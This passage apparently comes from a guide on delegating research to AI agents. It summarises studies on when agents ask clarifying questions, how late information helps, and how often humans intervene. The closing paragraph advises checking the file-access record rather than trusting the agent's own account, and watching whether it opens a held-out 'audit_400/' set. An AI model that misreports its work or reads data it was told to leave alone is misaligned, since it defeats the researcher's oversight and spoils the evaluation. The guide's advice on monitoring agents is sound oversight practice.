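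The agents got no replies, but Huang and colleagues estimated how much replies would have helped. For every run in which an agent had asked something, they replaced the result with the same system's average on the full version of the task. This raised success from 12.5 to 36.6 percent when the goal was missing, but only from zero to 3.2 percent when the constraints were missing. An agent can tell that it doesn't know what to produce, but it has no reason to ask about a rule that nobody has mentioned. So she can leave some details of the question for the agent to ask about, but she can't rely on it to ask about the 400 transcripts.

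When the agent receives information also matters. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) removed a piece of information from tasks and supplied it at different points during the work. They measured how often at least one of three attempts succeeded. In one set of tasks, this rate was 0.80 when agents had the goal from the start and 0.40 when they never received it. Supplying the goal a tenth of the way through gave 0.78, but waiting until three-tenths gave only 0.50, and by seven-tenths the information no longer helped. When the missing information was an input, such as which data source to use, the rate was 0.33 if agents never received it, 0.46 if they received it a tenth of the way through, and 0.36 if they received it halfway through.

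Late news of a constraint was still useful in a set of code repairs. Success was 0.56 without it, and 0.68 even when it arrived nine-tenths of the way through. A delegator who suddenly remembers a rule should therefore mention it, however late. (Some of these figures come from only a handful of tasks, and none of the tasks was research.)

When Gulati and colleagues let agents decide whether to ask questions, GPT-5.2 asked in 52 percent of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23 percent and Gemini 3 Flash in none. The first question came on average 43 percent of the way through for GPT-5.2 and halfway through for Claude, which is far too late to ask about a missing goal. *AM-Bench* tested several newer models, which may be better at this but still rarely asked.

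The delegator can encourage questions in the brief. *LHAW* (2026), the benchmark that supplied those tasks, includes a standing instruction that the task may be missing critical information and that the agent should ask the user for it. She can also schedule questions before the work starts and at the first result she can check. In the probe brief, that result is the test on the original models, which should take up only a small part of the work. She may be away when a question arrives, so a default also helps, such as "if I don't answer within an hour, leave the probe alone and note the question in your report."

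The delegator should expect to step in even when things go well. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines tasks that the company's researchers gave to coding agents. Over six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. An AI classifier identified the successes and the interventions, and OpenAI doesn't separate interventions that corrected the agent's mistakes from those that supplied context the researcher had forgotten to give. If many supplied forgotten context, better briefs would reduce the number. But even a perfect brief can't include what the delegator learns from the first results, so she should keep some time free on the day the agent runs.

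The scientists Ai2 interviewed wanted to check more than the answer. Several went back to the original publications because they worried that confident summaries might contain subtle mistakes. Ai2 adds that researchers may also need to know which sources an agent left out, whether it followed the method they asked for, and what information it opened. The interviewees came from a network Ai2 built through an earlier survey, so they may not be typical. Still, their concerns suggest what to look at during a check-in. For the probe, the researcher could look through the computer's record of opened files, which doesn't depend on the agent's account of what it did. If `audit_400/` appears there on Wednesday, she still has two days to find another audit set.
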